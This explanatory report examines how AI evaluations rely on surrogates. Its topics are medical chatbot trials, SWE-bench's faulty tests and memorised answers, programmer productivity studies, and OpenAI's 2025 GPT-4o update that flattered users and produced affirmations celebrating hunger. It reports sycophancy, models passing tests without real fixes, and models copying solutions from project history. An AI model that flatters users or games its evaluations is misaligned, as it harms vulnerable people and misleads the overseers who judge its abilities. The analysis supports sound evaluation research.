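All three models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Newer models may well do better with users, but more medical knowledge would hardly help, since these three already named the right condition when they had the facts. Newer models would need to ask better questions and give clearer advice. OpenAI reports progress on asking questions. In its comparison, doctors found that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, failed to ask for necessary context less often than older models or doctors did.

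*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an earlier study of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, with less encouraging results. Researchers gave the product written cases, and in more than half of the emergencies it advised the patient to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Both this study and OpenAI's comparison evaluated only replies, so neither shows whether people who use the newer models make better decisions.

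### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

GPT-4o did better when the person using it was a clinician. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult, which sends clinicians' notes to GPT-4o during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red light, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. They take the patient's history and make the final decision, so the patient doesn't have to know which symptoms matter or choose between possible diagnoses.

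Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

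A count of errors is also a surrogate. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. Chance could easily explain this difference, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered.

The doctors also rated notes rather than visits. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. The largest reduction, 32 per cent, was in history-taking errors, where a rater cannot easily tell whether the clinician didn't ask a question or just didn't write down the answer.

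Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. The tool reduced treatment errors by 22 per cent according to GPT-4.1's ratings and by 13 per cent according to the doctors' ratings. A developer who relied on GPT-4.1's ratings alone would have overstated the reduction.

A second, registered trial at Penda used a patient outcome as its primary outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. However, the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45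 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. But the investigators found no improvement in the correct use of antibiotics, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children. Clinicians often didn't act on the advice. Experts judged about 92 per cent of a sample of red-alert responses to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20 per cent of them.

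The tool may still help patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real benefit is hard to detect. The investigators would have needed about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, which is roughly the effect they estimated. Rare benefits are even harder to measure. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* suggests that detecting modest effects on hospital admissions or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

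### Unstated assumptions about users

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that medical benchmarks mislead because their designers leave assumptions about users unstated. Task assumptions are about the conversation, such as who writes the question and whether the model can reply more than once. Designers can remove these by building a more realistic benchmark. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, such as whether people follow the advice, and designers cannot test them using conversations alone.

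Raman and colleagues give the example of a trial by Abaluck and colleagues, in which health workers thought their notes were better when a language model had helped with them, but were no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. The evaluation was based on the assumption that a favourable opinion of the notes meant better care.

The argument can be written as a sum. If R_B is a model's performance on the benchmark and R_D its performance in use, then

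R_D − R_B = Σ Γₐ,

where Γₐ is the change in performance when assumption a no longer holds. Raman and colleagues applied this to the Oxford trial by relaxing the assumptions in turn.

| What the researchers tested | Relevant condition named | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model given a doctor's description in one message | 95% | |
| Model given a user's description in one message | 83% | −12 |
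| Model in a conversation with a user | 64% | −19 |
| User's own final answer | 34% | −30 |

The first two drops come from task assumptions and total 31 points. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 to outcome assumptions, so a better benchmark could close only about half the gap. The split is rough because, as they acknowledge, the size of each step depends on the order in which they relax the assumptions, and the figures come from a single trial. They also treat 34 per cent as the models' performance in use, although the participants were acting, so their calculation omits any difference between actors and sick people.

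Their remedy starts with a form called a BenchmarkCard. On it, the benchmark's designers state who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the necessary facts, whether the model gets one message or several, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome they measured. A hospital that wants to use the model compares the card with its own plans. It then collects some real conversations to see how far performance falls, and runs user studies or randomised trials to test the most important assumptions about outcomes. Nobody has yet shown that the cards improve decisions.

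The most serious objection is cost. Raman and colleagues reply that a hospital needs only a few sample conversations to test task assumptions, and can use expert knowledge to judge assumptions it cannot test. The first point is convincing, but the second is weak, because doctors relied on expert knowledge when they wrongly assumed that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives.

That leaves user studies and trials, which are slow as well as expensive. The models in the Oxford trial were nearly two years old by the time *Nature Medicine* published it. Agweyu and colleagues likewise describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. A developer can fairly complain that trial results often apply to a product that people no longer use.

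Some findings should still apply to newer models, though. People will probably keep forgetting to mention where it hurts, whichever chatbot they use, and developers can design for that. Whether a trial is worth its cost also depends on how many people the chatbot affects. A small clinic network could not run a trial for every update, but a company that answers health questions from 230 million people a week could afford to recruit 1,300 of them to test each major model.

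## Coding benchmarks and whether the code is usable

Code should be easier to evaluate than medical advice, because a computer can run it and check what it does. Since 2024, AI developers have commonly reported scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests code this way. Researchers have compared these scores with the judgement of working programmers, and studied whether AI saves programmers time and gets more software to users.

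### How SWE-bench marks a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real projects on GitHub, a website where programmers develop many widely used programs in public. Each project keeps its code in a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an issue. Someone with a fix submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

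Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the pull requests where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it, which left 2,294 tasks.

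One task comes from SymPy, a program for algebra. A user had reported that a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x−1), and the test runs the function on that expression and checks the result. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, 438,000 lines on average, but not the tests. It must write a patch, a set of edits to the code. The benchmark's software applies the patch, then runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with others that passed both before and after. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 1.96 per cent.

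The tests are a surrogate for the maintainers' decision to merge, which is itself a surrogate for whether the change helps the people who use the program.

### OpenAI's 500-task subset

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work without supervision, an ability its safety policy treats as a possible danger. Its staff noticed that some tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user complained that the library ignored a setting. The hidden test passes only if the patch makes the library print a particular warning, word for word. The maintainers chose that wording in a discussion the model never sees.

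OpenAI hired 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks. The reviewers flagged 61.1 per cent of the 1,699 for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 per cent for vague descriptions. From the rest, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators selected 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from keeping easier tasks. But the tasks are small, and the reviewers estimated that fewer than one in ten would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

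SWE-bench Verified soon became a standard figure in model launches, but two companies that both report a score on it may have measured different things, like two trials that both registered "bleeding" as their outcome but defined it differently. A model needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it open files and run commands. On an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on its scaffold. *SWE-rebench* (2025) reports that teams usually run the benchmark themselves and often tune their scaffolds on its tasks. Some let the model make several attempts and submit the best. Epoch AI, a research group, runs the models itself on 484 of the 500 tasks and publishes the scores in *SWE-bench Verified*.

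### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a direct test of the surrogate. It recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects and asked them to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any other pull request. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

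The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches. Reviewers differ in taste and standards change, so some of their rejections of AI patches must also be noise. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. On average the adjusted rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points.

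Many of the rejected patches worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the program, and some passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. Small flaws do not explain the gap, because the models' scores were still only about half their test scores when METR counted every patch that a maintainer judged more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable.

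METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do a task that the model succeeds at half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
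| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first by both standards. GPT-5 came second by the tests but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR found that it wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models, which helps explain the difference. Five models are far too few to estimate a trial-level association, but the test scores could have misled a customer choosing between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

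METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style faults. The maintainers could not run the automatic checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the AI patches to pass review. All the models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

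### Faulty tests and remembered answers

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

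The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One task involves changing Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so a patch that solves the problem but uses a different name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functionality that was not in the description. For example, a SymPy programmer had fixed three issues in a single pull request, but the task description covers only one of them, while the tests check all three.

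OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. If a model could not pass any of the 82, its highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a setting called `edit_only` that is not specified in the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1. This is a sign of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. The risk was foreseeable because the projects, their issues and their fixes are all public, and OpenAI had warned of it in 2024.

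OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could recite the problem and the exact lines of the solution from the task's identification number alone. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for contamination by comparing results on older and newer tasks, and found little difference for most models. But those models solved so few tasks that the comparison could hardly have revealed much.

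OpenAI did not estimate how much of any model's score came from memory. But the 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months, so a lead of a few points on this benchmark could easily come from memory. This does not prove that the recent progress was illusory, because some of those solutions may have been good guesses and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

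Faulty tests lowered the score by rejecting correct patches, while contamination and lenient tests raised it. These errors need not cancel out, and they affect some models more than others. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* used an AI auditor to find faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Removing those tasks raised the models' average performance by 9.9 per cent and changed their ranking. Coding benchmarks were still among the soundest in that audit. The auditor found major faults in 14.1 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 41.5 per cent of medical ones.

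OpenAI's audit seems to contradict one of METR's results. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The results differ partly because the organisations chose their cases differently. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common, while METR's 31 patches were left over from a pilot and a later check. METR's sample was also small, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent. Finally, OpenAI's engineers assessed whether a test could reject a correct solution, whereas the maintainers assessed whether a particular patch was good enough to merge, so they could judge a patch bad even if the test it failed was unfair.

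The answer matters for METR's main finding, because METR assumed that maintainers would have refused every patch that failed the tests. Suppose a model wrote correct patches for all the 16 per cent of tasks that OpenAI found faulty, and the tests rejected every one. If maintainers had accepted those patches as readily as human ones, the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 8. If they had accepted only about half, as they did with the AI patches that passed, it would shrink to about 16. Faulty tests could therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

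### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It announced the change and gave its reasons, as CONSORT requires of investigators who change an outcome. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the tasks require substantial changes across several files, and extra notes supply details that the original issues left out. To limit contamination, the benchmark's creators bought private code from start-ups and took the public tasks from projects whose licences make it legally harder to use the code in commercial training data. OpenAI's probe found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was rarer than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

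The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it.

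The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two. The engineers also found that in 9.4 per cent of all public tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

The audit also casts doubt on the highest scores. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70 per cent. A score of 80.3 per cent must therefore include at least 10 points from broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or answers the model had already seen. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its ranking of coding tools because some models had copied solutions from the project's record of past changes, which came with the code.

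OpenAI stood to benefit from the retirement of SWE-bench Pro. In Artificial Analysis' ranking, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on that benchmark, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. OpenAI's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its audit but doesn't justify dismissing it. Outsiders can inspect the 731 tasks, and Artificial Analysis, which does not sell a coding model, had already dropped the benchmark for a different fault.

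### Whether programmers work faster

A patch that a maintainer would merge may still not save time if a programmer spends longer instructing the model and correcting its work than writing the code would have taken. In early 2025, when the best models could solve roughly half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether using AI saved programmers time.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The outcome was the change in completion time:

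S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1.

The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval, 2 to 39 per cent longer). Before starting, the programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

The programmers had to define each task before the coin flip, so using AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies counted lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, and found gains of 14 to 51 per cent. AI can raise all these counts without more work getting done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to divide one change into several.

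Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows programmers in general. Their participants knew their projects extremely well, the projects had high standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and fewer than half of the programmers had used the main AI tool before. The models also improved quickly. METR (2026) described a second trial, begun in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero and extended to a 9 per cent increase in time.

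METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, which were presumably the ones where AI helps most. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Drug companies have the same difficulty recruiting patients for a confirmatory trial of a drug that doctors can already prescribe.

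Surveys avoid this problem, but people are poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers what difference AI made to them. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI can save a lot of time on work that matters little, such as an interactive chart that takes a researcher an hour instead of days. These estimates may still be too high, because METR's own staff, who knew how badly participants in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains than any other group.

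### More code, and how much of it reaches users

Companies more often count pull requests, and one software company made the count an official target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 programmers there. The average programmer's monthly total rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper compared programmers before and after they took up AI with colleagues in the same months, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI with some confidence. The rest came from changes across the whole company, which AI may also have helped cause.

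The study by He and colleagues found little sign that programmers had split up their work to meet the target, which Goodhart's law suggests they would do. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse.

Human review, which the target did not count, declined. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review expanded to cover most of the code. Nobody yet knows whether this will cause trouble later, since faults in software can take years to surface. He and colleagues say their checks "do not show the value of the added code".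 It is also unclear how common the decline in review is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests in public AI projects, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the difference disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to the release of a new version of the software. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

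| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company could truthfully report that AI had multiplied its programmers' output by 17 or by 1.3, depending on the measure it chose. Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent.

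Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and more code does little to replace that work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and invented equal weights, shows what this implies. Let X be the amount of code, H the human work of review and release, and Y the finished output, all starting at 1. Then

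Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code could not raise it above 1.26. If the company also doubled its capacity for review and release, Y would rise to about 2.3.

AI adoption was not random, and programmers may start using a new tool just as they enter a busy period. To reduce this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and tested their method on coding tools that did not use AI. Such a bias would inflate the effect in every row of the table, so it is unlikely to explain why the effect shrinks from row to row.

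Releases are still a surrogate, because people may not want the software. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and less or hardly at all in the other two. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four marketplaces. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people needed longer to find them. They also had no data on software that companies build for internal use, where AI may be more valuable.

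### What benchmarks still do well, and what developers report now

Benchmarks remain useful for comparing models under the same conditions. They are cheap to rerun, and an outside group such as Epoch AI can repeat a developer's test. They also detect large improvements. The rise from 2 per cent on SWE-bench in 2023 to about 80 per cent on its successor was far too big for faulty tests to explain, and the maintainers in METR's study preferred the newest model to the oldest. Small differences between leading models' scores are much less informative, as are attempts to convert a score into hours saved or staff replaced.

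OpenAI did not name a replacement for SWE-bench Pro. It called for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models, and had earlier pointed to its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. Artificial Analysis' ranking now includes DeepSWE, and after that change its top two tools, Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5, were one point apart. The SWE-bench team has released CodeClash, which gives models a broad goal instead of a single issue, and ProgramBench, which requires them to write whole programs from scratch. These tests are closer to real programming, but they also measure the code rather than what people gain from it.

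Anthropic also publishes surveys of its staff when it releases some of its models. METR notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, while one for Claude Mythos had 130. METR recommends asking about the value of the work instead of its speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the employees who do the work. AI developers could probably also publish firmer evidence with little effort. The company that He and colleagues studied already had records of which AI-written changes its engineers had merged, reversed or approved without comment, and an AI developer that writes software with its own models likely has the same records.

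## The 2025 ChatGPT update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in offline evaluations and in A/B tests with users. Four days later the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people and agreed with false or harmful ideas, a behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI had used users' approval both in training the model and in testing it.

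### How OpenAI built and tested the update

ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated several times since its launch in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update works. Staff first train the model on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Separate signals can cover whether a reply is correct, safe or liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

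The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding and personality among other things, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

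OpenAI released the update to all users on 24 and 25 April. Users soon posted examples of its flattery, some of them disturbing. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

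OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It blamed the update's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call".

### How much return visits counted

OpenAI's two accounts hardly mention whether people came back to ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives return visits a larger role. For this article, the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, then A/B tested those. It released one known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

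The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This defends the measure in general but does not explain what part it played in April.

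The rollback did not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the version that OpenAI restored was one of them. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. An A/B test compares a new version only with the current one, so if each version flatters slightly more than the last and scores slightly better, no single test will show how much the flattery has increased over several updates.

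Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o's popularity did not come from greater ability. OpenAI trained updates on users' choices in millions of head-to-head comparisons of replies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in To Vima. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users. Yet early versions trained heavily on such choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to a second *Journal* article quoted in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Some of the extra approval may have come from clearer or friendlier writing, which is a real benefit, so these results cannot show how much of it was for flattery.

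### Training directly on a surrogate

A rating given straight after a reply measures whether the user approves of it. Suppose that approval has only two sources, how much the reply helps (H) and how much it flatters (F):

R = H + F.

Suppose also that H and F vary independently between candidate versions of a model, each following a bell curve, with standard deviations σ_H and σ_F. If a developer picks a version for its high rating, the expected gain in helpfulness is

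gain in H = gain in R × σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_F²),

and the rest of the gain is flattery. The table shows what happens on average when a developer picks the highest-rated of ten versions. All the numbers are invented.

| | Versions differ mainly in helpfulness | Versions differ mainly in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of helpfulness | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of flattery | 1 | 2 |
| Gain in rating | 3.44 | 3.44 |
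| Gain in helpfulness | 2.75 | 0.69 |
| Gain in flattery | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Net benefit, if each point of flattery does half a point of harm | 2.41 | −0.69 |

The developer sees the same rise in ratings in both columns. In the first, users are much better off. In the second, the winning version is slightly more helpful than average, but its flattery harms users more than the extra help benefits them.

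Training can move a developer from the first column to the second. While a model rarely flatters users, its replies differ mostly in how helpful they are, and a developer who checked would find a correlation of 0.89 between rating and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then produces many new kinds of reply. A model can add praise to almost any answer more easily than it can get a hard question right, so flattery soon accounts for more of the differences between replies, and the correlation falls to 0.45, as in the second column. Users' tastes have not changed, but the evidence for relying on the rating came from replies that the model no longer writes.

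A similar calculation suggests how several harmless-looking changes could have added up. Let the primary reward signal be H − F, so that it penalises flattery, and give the user rating a weight of w and the primary signal the remaining 1 − w. The total reward is then

w(H + F) + (1 − w)(H − F) = H + (2w − 1)F.

Training reduces flattery when w is below one-half and increases it when w is above one-half. If w starts at 0.4 and two changes each add 0.08, either change alone would look safe because it raises w only to 0.48. Together they raise it to 0.56, and the model starts learning to flatter. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it uses more than two signals, but this example fits its account of changes that "had looked beneficial individually".

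A developer can adjust a model after every batch of replies, towards whatever earns a higher score. Medicine has no close equivalent. Drug companies screen compounds on laboratory measures, and doctors raise doses until a reading looks right, as they did with epoetin, but the molecule itself stays the same throughout a trial. Nobody could redesign encainide after each patient so that it suppressed more extra heartbeats. Goodhart's law is therefore a much more immediate problem for a model than for a drug.

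Leaving the thumbs ratings out of training would not remove the pressure entirely. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that releasing an update only if it passes a retention test is a step of optimisation, since the company keeps the changes that bring people back and discards the others. This step is much cruder than reinforcement learning, because the company compares a handful of versions instead of a vast number of replies. But in the table, choosing among only ten versions was enough to leave users worse off.

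### The case for approval and retention

Users often know what helps them. Someone who wanted a clearer letter can tell whether they got one, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also exposed the April update's fault within days, after the offline evaluations had missed it. The people who complained may not have been typical, since users in the A/B test had liked the same version. But people's opinion of a model after a weekend of use can also differ from their reaction to a single reply, which is all that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records.

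OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that people will return, and eventually subscribe, if ChatGPT really helps them. It rejects time spent as a measure of success because a shorter visit can mean that the user finished sooner. The argument about return visits is convincing for tasks where users soon notice bad advice, such as fixing a spreadsheet. It is much less convincing for a person with a growing delusion, who may come back because the chatbot agrees. Return visits are ambiguous even in ordinary use, and Schultzberg's customer-support example counts a second contact within seven days as a failure.

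Some people still valued GPT-4o after months of use. One man told the *Journal* that it had talked him out of suicide and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after many users objected. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day, though most no longer had the option. The users who defended GPT-4o knew it far better than any tester did, and a developer should be slow to overrule them. But their accounts, like those of the patients who defended bevacizumab, cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Families of people who killed themselves have blamed the same model in lawsuits.

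The strongest practical argument for using approval as a metric is that longer-term outcomes, particularly rare harms, are hard to observe. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users. A company would need about 400,000 users in each arm of an A/B test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a new version that raised this rate by a quarter. Few companies could manage that, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so the test would have involved fewer than one in 500 of them. OpenAI would still have had to decide what counts as a sign of psychosis and search conversations for it, which it was not yet doing.

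Developers can also measure wellbeing directly. Before the April update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but a developer still cannot assume that its most frequent users are the ones it helps most.

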